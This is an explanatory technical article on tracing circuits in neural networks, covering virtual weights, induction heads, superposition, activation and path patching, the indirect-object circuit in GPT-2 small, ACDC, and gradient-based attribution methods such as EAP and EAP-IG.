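# Tracing circuits in neural networks: attribution graphs over neurons and features

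## What a circuit is and how a network becomes a graph

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation graph that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text. Circuit tracing means finding that part and checking the claim. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain the steps a network takes from input to output in terms of its weights, the numbers set automatically during training. A large language model has billions of weights, and no engineer decides what any single one is for.

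The term "circuit" comes from research on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used it in *Zoom In* for a subgraph of a network, meaning a set of units and the weighted connections between them. Researchers now mostly trace circuits in transformers, the architecture behind language models.

### Inside one transformer layer

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a number called a logit for each token in its vocabulary (often around 50,000 tokens). A higher logit means the model assigns a higher probability to that token coming next.

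First, a look-up table called the embedding gives each token a vector, hundreds of numbers long in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing of its own, which is why *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel.

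Each layer then has two parts. The first is attention, the only place where information moves from one token position to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. To settle where to look, it computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at every position up to and including that one, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and passes the results through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares adding up to one. Those shares are the attention pattern, written A. To settle what to copy, the head multiplies the stream vector x at each position by a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and adds up the results in the proportions that A lays down:

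output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

With the pattern A held fixed, this is a linear function of the stream, so doubling every x doubles the output. The pattern is not linear in x, because queries multiply keys and the result goes through a softmax. The part of the head that computes the pattern is called the QK circuit (query and key), and the part that determines what is read from each position and written to the output is called the OV circuit (output and value).

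The second part of the layer is the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix to get one number per neuron, called its pre-activation. It then applies a nonlinear function. The simplest, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the result, and the value of that coordinate is the neuron's activation. Each neuron has an input direction, the pattern in the stream that raises its pre-activation, and an output direction, the vector it adds back to the stream in proportion to its activation.

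After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream into logits, and this step is linear too. However, before each part takes its input, a normalisation step rescales the stream vector by an amount that depends on the vector itself, so this step is not linear. Elhage and colleagues fold most of it into the neighbouring weights and ignore the variable scale.

### From the residual stream to a graph

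A neuron s in layer 3 can contribute directly to a neuron t in layer 20 at the same token position, without going through the sixteen layers in between. The pre-activation of t is the dot product of its input direction with the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, the dot product splits into one term per component. The term for s is its activation times the dot product of its output direction with the input direction of t.

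That second factor, the dot product of the two directions, is a virtual weight. It isn't stored in the model's files, but it connects s to t as an ordinary weight connects neighbouring layers in a simpler network. Virtual weights also connect heads, tokens and logits. When a connection crosses from one position to another, the product includes a head's O and V matrices. Any component can therefore connect directly to any later one, and a directed graph can represent the whole computation.

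A node in this graph is one unit, such as a head, a neuron, a learned feature or an input token, usually at a single token position. An edge is a directed connection from one node to a later one, with a weight for how much the first affects the second. A path is a chain of edges, for example from an input token through two heads to a logit. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token position back to an earlier one, so the graph has no loops. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) represents the network as a graph G = (V, E) of nodes and edges, and formally defines a circuit as a subgraph C whose nodes all come from V and edges all come from E. It adds that the circuit should be the minimal subgraph responsible for the task. Any subgraph satisfies the formal definition, but whether it is minimal and responsible for the task is an empirical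 question, and answering that question is most of the difficulty in circuit tracing.

In this graph, the residual stream carries the connections between nodes and is seldom a node itself. Elhage and colleagues point out that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a fifty-layer model, the stream therefore carries the outputs of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and passes them to equally many neurons above. Following separate contributions through such a vector is easier than reading it directly.

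### Three quantities behind one arrow

In a circuit diagram, an arrow from s to t can mean at least three different things, and a reader who confuses them will misread the diagram. A made-up example with small numbers shows the differences.

Suppose the virtual weight from a source s to a target t is 0.5. This weight depends only on the model's parameters, so it is the same for every input. If s has an activation of 3 on a particular prompt, it contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the pre-activation of t. This contribution is an attribution score. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) defines the edges of its graphs as source activation times virtual weight. On a prompt where s is inactive, the score is zero, however large the weight.

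The remaining quantity is the effect of an intervention. Suppose all other inputs to t sum to −0.5, so that its pre-activation is 1.0 and, with a ReLU, so is its activation. If we run the model again with s forced to zero, a neuron in layer 10 that s had kept inactive becomes active and adds 0.8 to t. The pre-activation of t is now −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, so its activation has dropped by 0.7. We now have three numbers for the same arrow, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.7, all of them correct. The last includes the effects of every route from s to t and everything that changed along the way, and it would be different if the experimenter had replaced the activation of s with its average instead of zero.

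A score is calculated from a single unaltered run, so only the intervention shows what the model does when s changes. This is why Ameisen and colleagues also perturb the features in separate experiments and compare the results with the graph's predictions. They report generally good qualitative agreement, with some deviations.

### Reading weights in an image model

In 2020, Olah and colleagues studied circuits in InceptionV1, an image classifier, using graphs whose arrows were the weights between neurons. They focused on neurons whose role they believed they understood. Their simplest case was a family of neurons that detect curves, each in a different orientation. The connection from an early, cruder curve detector to a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The positive weights lie along a curve, so the later neuron becomes active when the earlier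 one detects a matching piece of curve at each point along that line. The weights from early detectors for the opposite orientation are negative at the same places.

A larger circuit, spanning four layers, detects dogs' heads. One pathway responds to heads facing left and a mirrored one to heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and both then feed into neurons that respond to heads facing either way. The authors had expected a mess and were surprised by how orderly the circuit was.

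To test their account of the curve detectors, they checked the neurons against natural and synthetic images. They also used their account of the algorithm to write a set of weights by hand, which largely reproduced the original neurons' behaviour. By their standard, anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change after an edit to its weights. Their account left a long tail of small weights unexplained, and they produced the 5 × 5 grids by multiplying the weights of two successive layers, which ignores a ReLU between them.

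### Attention-only models as sums over paths

Language models needed a different treatment because they have attention heads, which image networks of this kind lack. Elhage and colleagues began with transformers that had at most two layers and no MLPs. Their main method, path expansion, uses ordinary algebra to turn a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per path from input to output. Each attention layer adds the output of its heads to its input, so two layers in succession amount to (1 + H₂)(1 + H₁), where H stands for all the heads of a layer. This multiplies out to 1 + H₁ + H₂ + H₂H₁. With twelve heads in each layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two.

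The direct path from embedding to unembedding can only reflect which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Paths through one head yield skip-trigrams, which consist of an earlier token, the current token, and a next token that becomes more probable. Reading skip-trigrams off the weights also revealed errors. One head can raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Because what it copies depends only on the earlier word "keep", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

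For a fixed attention pattern, each path in the sum is linear. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" therefore proposes a thought experiment: run the model once and record all attention patterns, then run it again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. Later tracing methods rely heavily on freezing attention patterns, which leaves unexplained why a head attends to particular positions.

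The best-known circuit from this work, the induction head, depends on this. For example, a text might contain "Mrs Dursley" once and then "Mrs" again. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" now holds information about "Mrs". A head in the second layer forms its query from the current token, "Mrs", and its keys from the copied information. The query matches the key at "Dursley", so the head attends to that position, and its OV circuit raises the logit for "Dursley". Neither head could do this alone. In a test on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary statistics about language are no help, the heads behaved as predicted.

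Path expansion stops at the nonlinearity in the MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. Elhage and colleagues thought the analysis could continue through the MLPs if individual neurons were interpretable, but they reported limited success in finding such neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found such neurons in InceptionV1, including one that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. This is a problem for circuits because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be told apart from the weight alone.

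In language models the problem looks more severe. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Only 5,203 of them, under 2 per cent, received an explanation that captured more than half of the variance in their activation. GPT-4 may have explained some of the rest poorly, and others may have no discernible pattern, so they cannot all be counted as polysemantic.

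The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis: networks represent more features than they have neurons, by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but for a number of nearly perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the effect in a network small enough to inspect. It squeezes a list of features x into fewer dimensions with a matrix W and then tries to recover them:

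x′ = ReLU(WᵀW x + b)

When only feature i is active, the recovered value for another feature j before the ReLU is xᵢ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ) + bⱼ, where Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the two features' directions. The first term is zero if these directions are perpendicular; otherwise it adds a false trace of j, called interference. A slightly negative bⱼ pushes small traces below zero, and the ReLU then sets them to zero. Large traces, or several at once, remain, so sharing dimensions helps only if features are rarely active together. Experiments with twenty features and five dimensions support this. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were often active, but as they became rarer it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

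That establishes superposition in a toy model, but the authors call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. The Alignment Forum post gives the example of a network that multiplies two numbers x and y using (x+y)² and (x−y)². Its neurons respond when either number is large, so they appear to mix two concepts, even though the problem has only two dimensions and the network doesn't need to fit in more features than it has room for. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) still treated it as an open question whether superposition is true of language models or just a useful way to think about them.

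If features lie along directions that don't match any single neuron, a separate model has to find them. This possibility led researchers to train sparse models with many more units than the layer they describe, hoping that each unit would stand for one pattern. Those units are the learned features that now serve as nodes in many circuits. Researchers again disagree about whether they are needed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features, while *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes most transformer neurons as polysemantic.

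### Linearity and sparsity

Linearity is one of two assumptions that all tracing methods rely on. It means that the joint effect of several nodes on a later one is the sum of their separate effects. This holds exactly for contributions to the residual stream, and for a head's output once its attention pattern is fixed. It does not hold in general across a softmax, a normalisation step or an MLP. Suppose a neuron stays fully active as long as either of two inputs is present. Removing either input alone changes nothing, but removing both silences the neuron. The two separate effects add up to zero, so a graph built from them would leave out both causes.

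The linear representation hypothesis sounds similar but is a different claim, that concepts correspond to directions in a network's activations. A concept could correspond to a direction and still have non-additive effects on the output. Sharkey and colleagues consider the weak form of the hypothesis, that some concepts correspond to directions, well supported, and cite work showing that the strong form, that all concepts do, is false for some models.

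Sparsity means that few nodes and edges matter on a given input. Without it, an accurate graph would be too large to be useful. Ameisen and colleagues count up to millions of edges even for short prompts, but they find that a small subgraph typically accounts for most of the significant paths. The superposition hypothesis uses "sparsity" in a different sense, to mean that each feature is rarely active across all inputs. Even when features are rare in that sense, hundreds of them may each contribute a little on a given prompt.

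A sparse graph misleads when many small contributions matter together, because someone who discards each one for being small will not notice their combined effect. Elhage and colleagues tested for this in their two-layer model, where each path through two successive heads had looked negligible. They froze the attention patterns and deleted all such paths at once. The model's predictions became only slightly worse, so the paths could be left out in that case. A diagram from the same analysis was missing other connections because of a software bug. It showed the second-layer heads taking input from only one first-layer head, but in the corrected version, two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

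## Measuring a connection by replacing activations

The most direct way to find out what a part of a network does is to change its activation during a run and see how the output changes. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call this an intervention-based approach, as opposed to approaches that only observe weights and activations. The best-known circuit found this way is in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with twelve layers of twelve attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model performs indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject.

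### The behaviour, the prompts and the metric

A narrow behaviour is easier to trace than a vague one, which may mix several circuits. In this task the answer is a single token, and a short algorithm can find it by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues built their prompts from 15 templates, using names, places and objects that are each one token long so that positions line up across prompts.

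Each prompt also needs a counterfactual prompt, and the difference between the two determines what an experiment can detect. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer, which changes both the identity of the answer and its place in the sentence. "John and Mary … Mary" also makes "John" the answer but keeps the answer in first place. A component that tracks only the answer's place would have the same activation in both prompts, so the experiment would miss it. Wang and colleagues mostly used three unrelated names, which leaves no right answer. Even then, both prompts call for a name, so the experiment misses heads that only establish that a name comes next. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend small changes for exploring and wide ones for confirming a finished circuit.

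The next choice is the output metric. Wang and colleagues mainly used the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. Because the unembedding is linear, the heads' direct contributions to the difference add up, apart from the final normalisation step. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. However, the metric ignores all other tokens, and the model gave the right name a mean probability of only 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model and task, which would make sense if the right name had to have the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

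Probability difference suits tasks with many right answers. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", any two-digit number above 17 is correct, so researchers add up the probabilities of all the right numbers and subtract those of the wrong ones. Because a softmax produces the probabilities, the same shift in logits changes them a lot near 0.5 and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

The KL divergence compares the entire output distribution P of the intact model with the distribution Q of the altered one:

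D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It needs no list of right and wrong answers, but it also registers changes unrelated to the task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found it the least flawed of the metrics they tried. A search that maximises the logit difference removes components that the model uses but that work against the right answer, so the resulting circuit can do the task better than the model.

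### What to put in place of an activation

Setting an activation to zero is simple and needs no second prompt. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may depend on the activation having roughly its usual value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they switched to the activation's mean over a set of prompts, which removes the information that varies across those prompts and keeps what is constant. They averaged over prompts with three unrelated names. In the original prompts one name always occurs twice, so averaging over those would have preserved the repetition that the circuit has to detect.

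A third option is the node's value on a counterfactual prompt. The model actually produces this value on some input, and the experimenter controls which information changes. Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend it. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses it by default because a preferred and a rejected answer form a ready-made pair, and offers zeros for cases where no pair exists. The choice of replacement value can change the score that a finished circuit receives.

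### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another:

1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and record the metric.
3. Run the original prompt again, overwrite one node with its stored value, and compute everything after it as usual.
4. Compare the metric with the one from step 2, then repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next node.

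This direction, often called noising, tests whether a node is necessary. The reverse, denoising, starts from the counterfactual prompt and sets one node to its value on the original prompt. It tests whether that node is sufficient to restore the right answer.

Noising and denoising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an invented circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Replacing the head, the neuron or either word with values from random words removes the answer, so noising finds all of them. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's restored value already includes the result of everything before it, while restoring the head does not help if "Peace" is still missing. If restoring a late part of the network brings the answer back, we therefore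 learn little about how many earlier parts the behaviour needs.

### Path patching

Patching a node changes everything downstream of it. If head A affects the output only through head B, or if A affects it directly while B adjusts the size of the effect, ordinary patching can show the same result. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure a single edge, from a sender to a receiver:

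1. Run the original and the counterfactual prompt and store all activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sender at its counterfactual value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Record what the receiver would now take in as its query, key or value.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only this input to the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.

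The drop in logit difference, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs, measures the importance of the edge. Freezing changes the result in the made-up example of the previous section. There, forcing neuron s to zero lowered the activation of t by only 0.7, because another neuron became active and partly compensated. With that neuron frozen, the pre-activation of t falls from 1.0 to −0.5 and its activation drops by the full 1.0.

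Wang and colleagues froze the heads but recomputed the MLPs, so an edge between two heads in their graph includes effects that pass through any MLPs in between. Whether a connection counts as direct depends on which nodes the graph contains.

### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues started at the logits and worked backwards. Using path patching from each head to the logits, they found three heads whose replacement greatly reduced the logit difference. These heads attended strongly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To check whether the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through each head's OV matrix and the unembedding. The input name was among the top five output tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They called these three heads the Name Mover Heads.

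The team next asked why these heads attend to "Mary" and not to "John". By patching the paths into the heads' queries, they found four earlier heads that influence this choice. When they altered all four, the Name Mover Heads shifted attention towards the first "John". Further rounds of patching brought the total to 26 of the model's 144 heads.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
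| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Give a similar signal, using what the Previous Token Heads copied |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | At the end of the prompt, steer the Name Mover Heads away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
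| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Mostly inactive in this role until the Name Mover Heads are gone |

The team then tested the circuit as a whole. They set everything outside it except the MLPs to mean values, and the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, which they report as a faithfulness of 87 per cent. They also tested completeness, which requires that removing any set of heads from both the circuit and the full model leaves the two performing similarly. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. But a greedy search for the worst set found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the model must contain relevant parts that the circuit lacks.

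The circuit also led to the prediction that a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors if the model finds the answer by detecting repetition. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which "John" had the higher logit from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4 per cent. This supports the claim that the model detects repetition, though Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of such prompts without the circuit.

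### The network as a causal graph

A neural network's causal graph is known from its architecture, and the same input always produces the same activations. An experimenter can therefore rerun a prompt with one activation changed and measure the exact effect for that prompt and replacement value. Researchers in medicine or economics can rarely repeat an event with one thing changed, and they have to infer what causes what. In a neural network, the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts and from replacement values that would never occur in normal use.

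An exact measurement doesn't show that a simple explanation is right. Causal abstraction, a framework developed by Geiger and colleagues, defines when a simpler graph matches a network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common causal language for activation and path patching. The simpler graph is an algorithm with a few variables, each assigned to some part of the network. An experimenter runs the algorithm on one input, but sets a variable to the value it has on a second input, then makes the corresponding swap of activations in the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if their outputs agree for all such swaps, for any two inputs.

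Results from Wang and colleagues can illustrate this, though they ran the experiment to separate two signals in the S-Inhibition Heads. Suppose the algorithm has one variable, whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names, and outputs the name in the other position. Suppose also that this variable corresponds to the output of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Patching in their outputs from prompts where the two names are swapped should then change the answer from "Mary" to "John". In the model, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so "John" had the higher logit on average.

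According to the same algorithm, the identity of the repeated name shouldn't matter. Yet outputs from prompts with random other names in the same places lowered the logit difference to 2.45. Wang and colleagues could approximate all six combinations they tried with a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 · place + 0.99 · name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the inverted one, and the name variable is 0 for a random name. The mean error was 7 per cent of the original logit difference, so the effects of the two signals were close to additive, as the linearity assumption requires. The one-variable algorithm predicts which name has the higher logit in all six averages, but explaining the size of the difference requires both variables.

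### Redundancy and backup heads

In the previous section, either of two inputs could keep a neuron active, so the inputs were redundant. Suppose an output equals max(a, b), with a = b = 1, and removing an input means setting it to zero. Without a, the output is max(0, 1) = 1, and without b it is max(1, 0) = 1, so the measured effect of removing each one alone is zero. Removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

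Denoising solves this problem, because restoring either input from a = b = 0 brings the output back to 1. It fails with min(a, b), where removing either input breaks the output but restoring only one does nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates. Running both directions can still miss inputs that matter. If the output needs any two of three inputs, removing only one or restoring only one changes nothing.

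GPT-2 small has a more awkward form of redundancy in which, unlike b in the example, some heads contribute more when others are removed. When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads that had contributed little before now supplied the name, and one of the two Negative Name Mover Heads began to help. The eight Backup Name Mover Heads in the table are the strongest of these replacements that did not already belong to another class. Testing one head at a time therefore underestimates the Name Mover Heads and can miss the backups entirely. Wang and colleagues suspect that this redundancy is a side effect of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, but they did not test this. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually compensate only in part, and cite a study in which they made up for about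 70 per cent of the lost effect.

A simpler circuit without the Backup and Negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit, so measuring faithfulness did not reveal the missing backups. Their absence showed only when Wang and colleagues removed further heads. The MLPs show a similar pattern. Removing any single one after the first layer left performance good, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues left the role of the MLPs to future work.

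Parallel contributions also occur in larger models. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven models with up to 7 billion parameters close brackets in code. They found many attention heads and neurons that independently promote the right token, often along with wrong ones. They projected each component's output through the unembedding and did not patch activations, so their result does not show whether one component could replace another.

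### Automating the search with ACDC

Wang and colleagues chose each round of patching by hand. Conmy and colleagues automated this part of the work with an algorithm called ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit Discovery. It takes a graph, a set of prompt pairs and a threshold τ, and runs as a loop:

1. Start with the full graph and go through the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the counterfactual prompt. Edges removed earlier stay replaced.
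3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
5. Continue with the next edge until no nodes are left.

Each test takes a forward pass, and the graph of GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The search can skip edges into nodes whose outgoing edges have all been removed, but it still takes thousands of passes and must be repeated for each new behaviour. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) ran ACDC on ten behaviours and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes for each. Indirect object identification took 11,918 passes and yielded a circuit of 211 edges.

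On the task of completing "from 1517 to 15", ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them were in the circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On the indirect object task, one run returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but missed the Negative Name Mover Heads. With a much lower threshold, the algorithm found those too, along with many heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed. The extra heads may be errors, or they may be real parts that the manual search missed, since the manual circuit is incomplete.

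The results also depend heavily on the metric. Conmy and colleagues measured agreement with the edges found by hand on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the indirect-object task, agreement was 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference.

Redundancy causes a different error here than in single tests. With max(a, b), the loop tests a first and removes it permanently because the output doesn't change. Removing b would then change the output, so b stays. The resulting circuit reproduces the output but lacks one of its two causes, and which one is missing depends on the search order. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer built to contain an OR gate.

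Tracing by hand and ACDC now matter mainly as the origin of current methods and as a baseline for comparison. Most newer methods estimate the effects of all edges from gradients in a few passes, or learn by gradient descent which edges to keep. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that a gradient-based method had the best average result on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. These faster methods can produce larger circuits. In Khadka's comparison, a gradient-based method needed 1,000 edges on the indirect-object task to match the faithfulness that ACDC reached with 211. ACDC remains practical for smaller models, and Bayat Makou and colleagues used it in 2026 to extract 75 circuits from models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Patching is still widely used because even circuits found from gradients have to be tested by replacing activations in the rest of the model.

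## Estimating connections with gradients, and where the linear estimate fails

One forward pass per connection is manageable in GPT-2 small, but the compute needed for exact patching rises steeply with larger models and finer nodes. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the results of all these experiments with one calculation. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to each activation. In much of the later work on the method, researchers have tried to find where the response isn't linear and correct for it.

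### A first-order estimate

Let a be a node's activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and M the metric. Patching the node measures M(a′) − M(a). A Taylor expansion writes this difference as a series:

M(a′) − M(a) = (a′ − a) · M′(a) + ½ (a′ − a)² · M″(a) + …

The first term is the activation difference times the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes as the activation begins to move away from a. The remaining terms depend on how the curve bends. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the others:

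estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

If the node's output is a vector, this is a dot product. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient for every activation in one backward pass from the output to the input. The estimate therefore needs one forward pass on each prompt, to get a and a′, and one backward pass on the original prompt, however many nodes there are.

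The made-up neurons s and t from the previous sections show what the dropped terms can contain. While t is active, its gradient with respect to s equals the weight between them, 0.5, so the estimated change in t when s goes from 3 to zero is (0 − 3) × 0.5 = −1.5. But t fell by only 1.0 when everything else was frozen, and by 0.7 when nothing else was frozen. The estimate doesn't account for the ReLU stopping t at zero. It also leaves out the neuron in layer 10 that compensates for s, because that neuron is inactive on the original prompt and its gradient there is zero.

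### From nodes to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and named the result edge attribution patching, or EAP. An edge from u to v carries the output of u into the input of v. That input is the sum of what all the incoming edges carry, so a small addition to any of them changes it by the same amount. All edges into v therefore share one gradient:

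score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v)

zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and counterfactual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the 32,491 edges end in only 445 inputs: a query, a key and a value input for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and the logits. One backward pass yields all 445 gradients. For 100 prompt pairs, patching every edge would take about 3.2 million forward passes, while EAP takes 200 forward and 100 backward passes.

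To get a circuit, Syed and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge's score, average over prompt pairs and keep the k edges with the highest averages. Edges that work against the right answer, such as those from the Negative Name Mover Heads, stay in the circuit because only the size of the score counts. Taking the absolute value before averaging matters because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, positive and negative effects on different prompts could otherwise cancel.

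EAP can't use the KL divergence as its metric because it takes its gradient from the intact model, where the divergence is at its minimum. The gradient there is zero, so every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as the logit difference. Averaged over three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

### Saturation

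Suppose a node's value v affects the output only through min(v, 1), so the output rises with v up to 1 and then stays flat. On the original prompt v is 3, and on the counterfactual prompt it is 0. Patching lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the true effect is a drop of 1. Estimates from the gradient depend on where one takes it:

| Gradient used | Calculation | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| At the original value, v = 3 | 3 × 0 | 0 |
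| At the counterfactual value, v = 0 | 3 × 1 | 3 |
| Average over the whole path from 0 to 3 | 3 × 1/3 | 1 |
| Average over ten points (0.3, 0.6, … 3.0) | 3 × 3/10 | 0.9 |
| Average over five points (0.6, 1.2, … 3.0) | 3 × 1/5 | 0.6 |

Attribution patching would give the estimate in the first row and drop the node from the circuit. The node is saturated, meaning that its value is so far into the flat region that small changes make no difference, although the full change does. Taking the gradient at the other end of the change overestimates the effect by a factor of three.

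The last three rows use integrated gradients, a 2017 technique first used to score a network's inputs. It averages the gradient along a straight line between the two values. The slope is 1 on the first third of the line and 0 on the rest, so the average is exactly 1/3. In practice, researchers estimate the average from a limited number of points. Three of the ten points lie below 1, where the slope is 1, but only one of the five does, so the five-point estimate is 40 per cent too low.

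Curvature can also make an estimate too large. Syed and colleagues examined the worst outliers on a task in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function. They moved the activation on an edge step by step from its original to its counterfactual value and plotted the metric. The curve was steep at first and then flattened, so the initial slope predicted a much larger change than patching produced. All the outliers they examined were edges from the embeddings. They suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an unusual input to the network, which may cause the bend.

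### Averaging gradients over blended prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined EAP with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It keeps the activation difference of EAP but takes the gradient from several runs on blended prompts. If x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and counterfactual prompt, the score is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), with the model run on x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

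for k from 1 to m. L is a loss, usually the metric times −1. With m = 1, the only run is on the original prompt and the formula reduces to EAP. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, which makes the method about five times as expensive as EAP but still independent of the number of edges. Since most of the runs are on blended prompts, where the KL divergence is not at its minimum, EAP-IG can also use that metric.

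A variant by Marks and colleagues interpolates the activation of a node instead of the embeddings. The model runs on the original prompt, and the node moves in steps from its counterfactual to its original value:

score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) · (1/n) Σᵢ ∂M/∂v, with v set to v(x′) + (i/n)(v(x) − v(x′))

This is the procedure in the saturation example. With enough steps it gives the exact effect of patching v, because the slopes along a line add up to the difference between its ends. EAP-IG doesn't guarantee this for an edge inside the network, because its runs change the whole prompt at once and the gradient at v is therefore measured with every other activation changed too. Interpolating nodes takes more computation as models get deeper, and Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG, their own method.

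Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The methods differed most on tasks such as subject-verb agreement, where the model continues "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. EAP's circuits with fewer than 1,000 edges had no faithfulness. Many of the heads EAP selected had no incoming edges, and when the researchers removed these dead ends from the circuits of 100 and 200 edges, nothing was left. EAP also gave a low score to an edge the task requires, from the embeddings to the first MLP, while EAP-IG gave it a high score.

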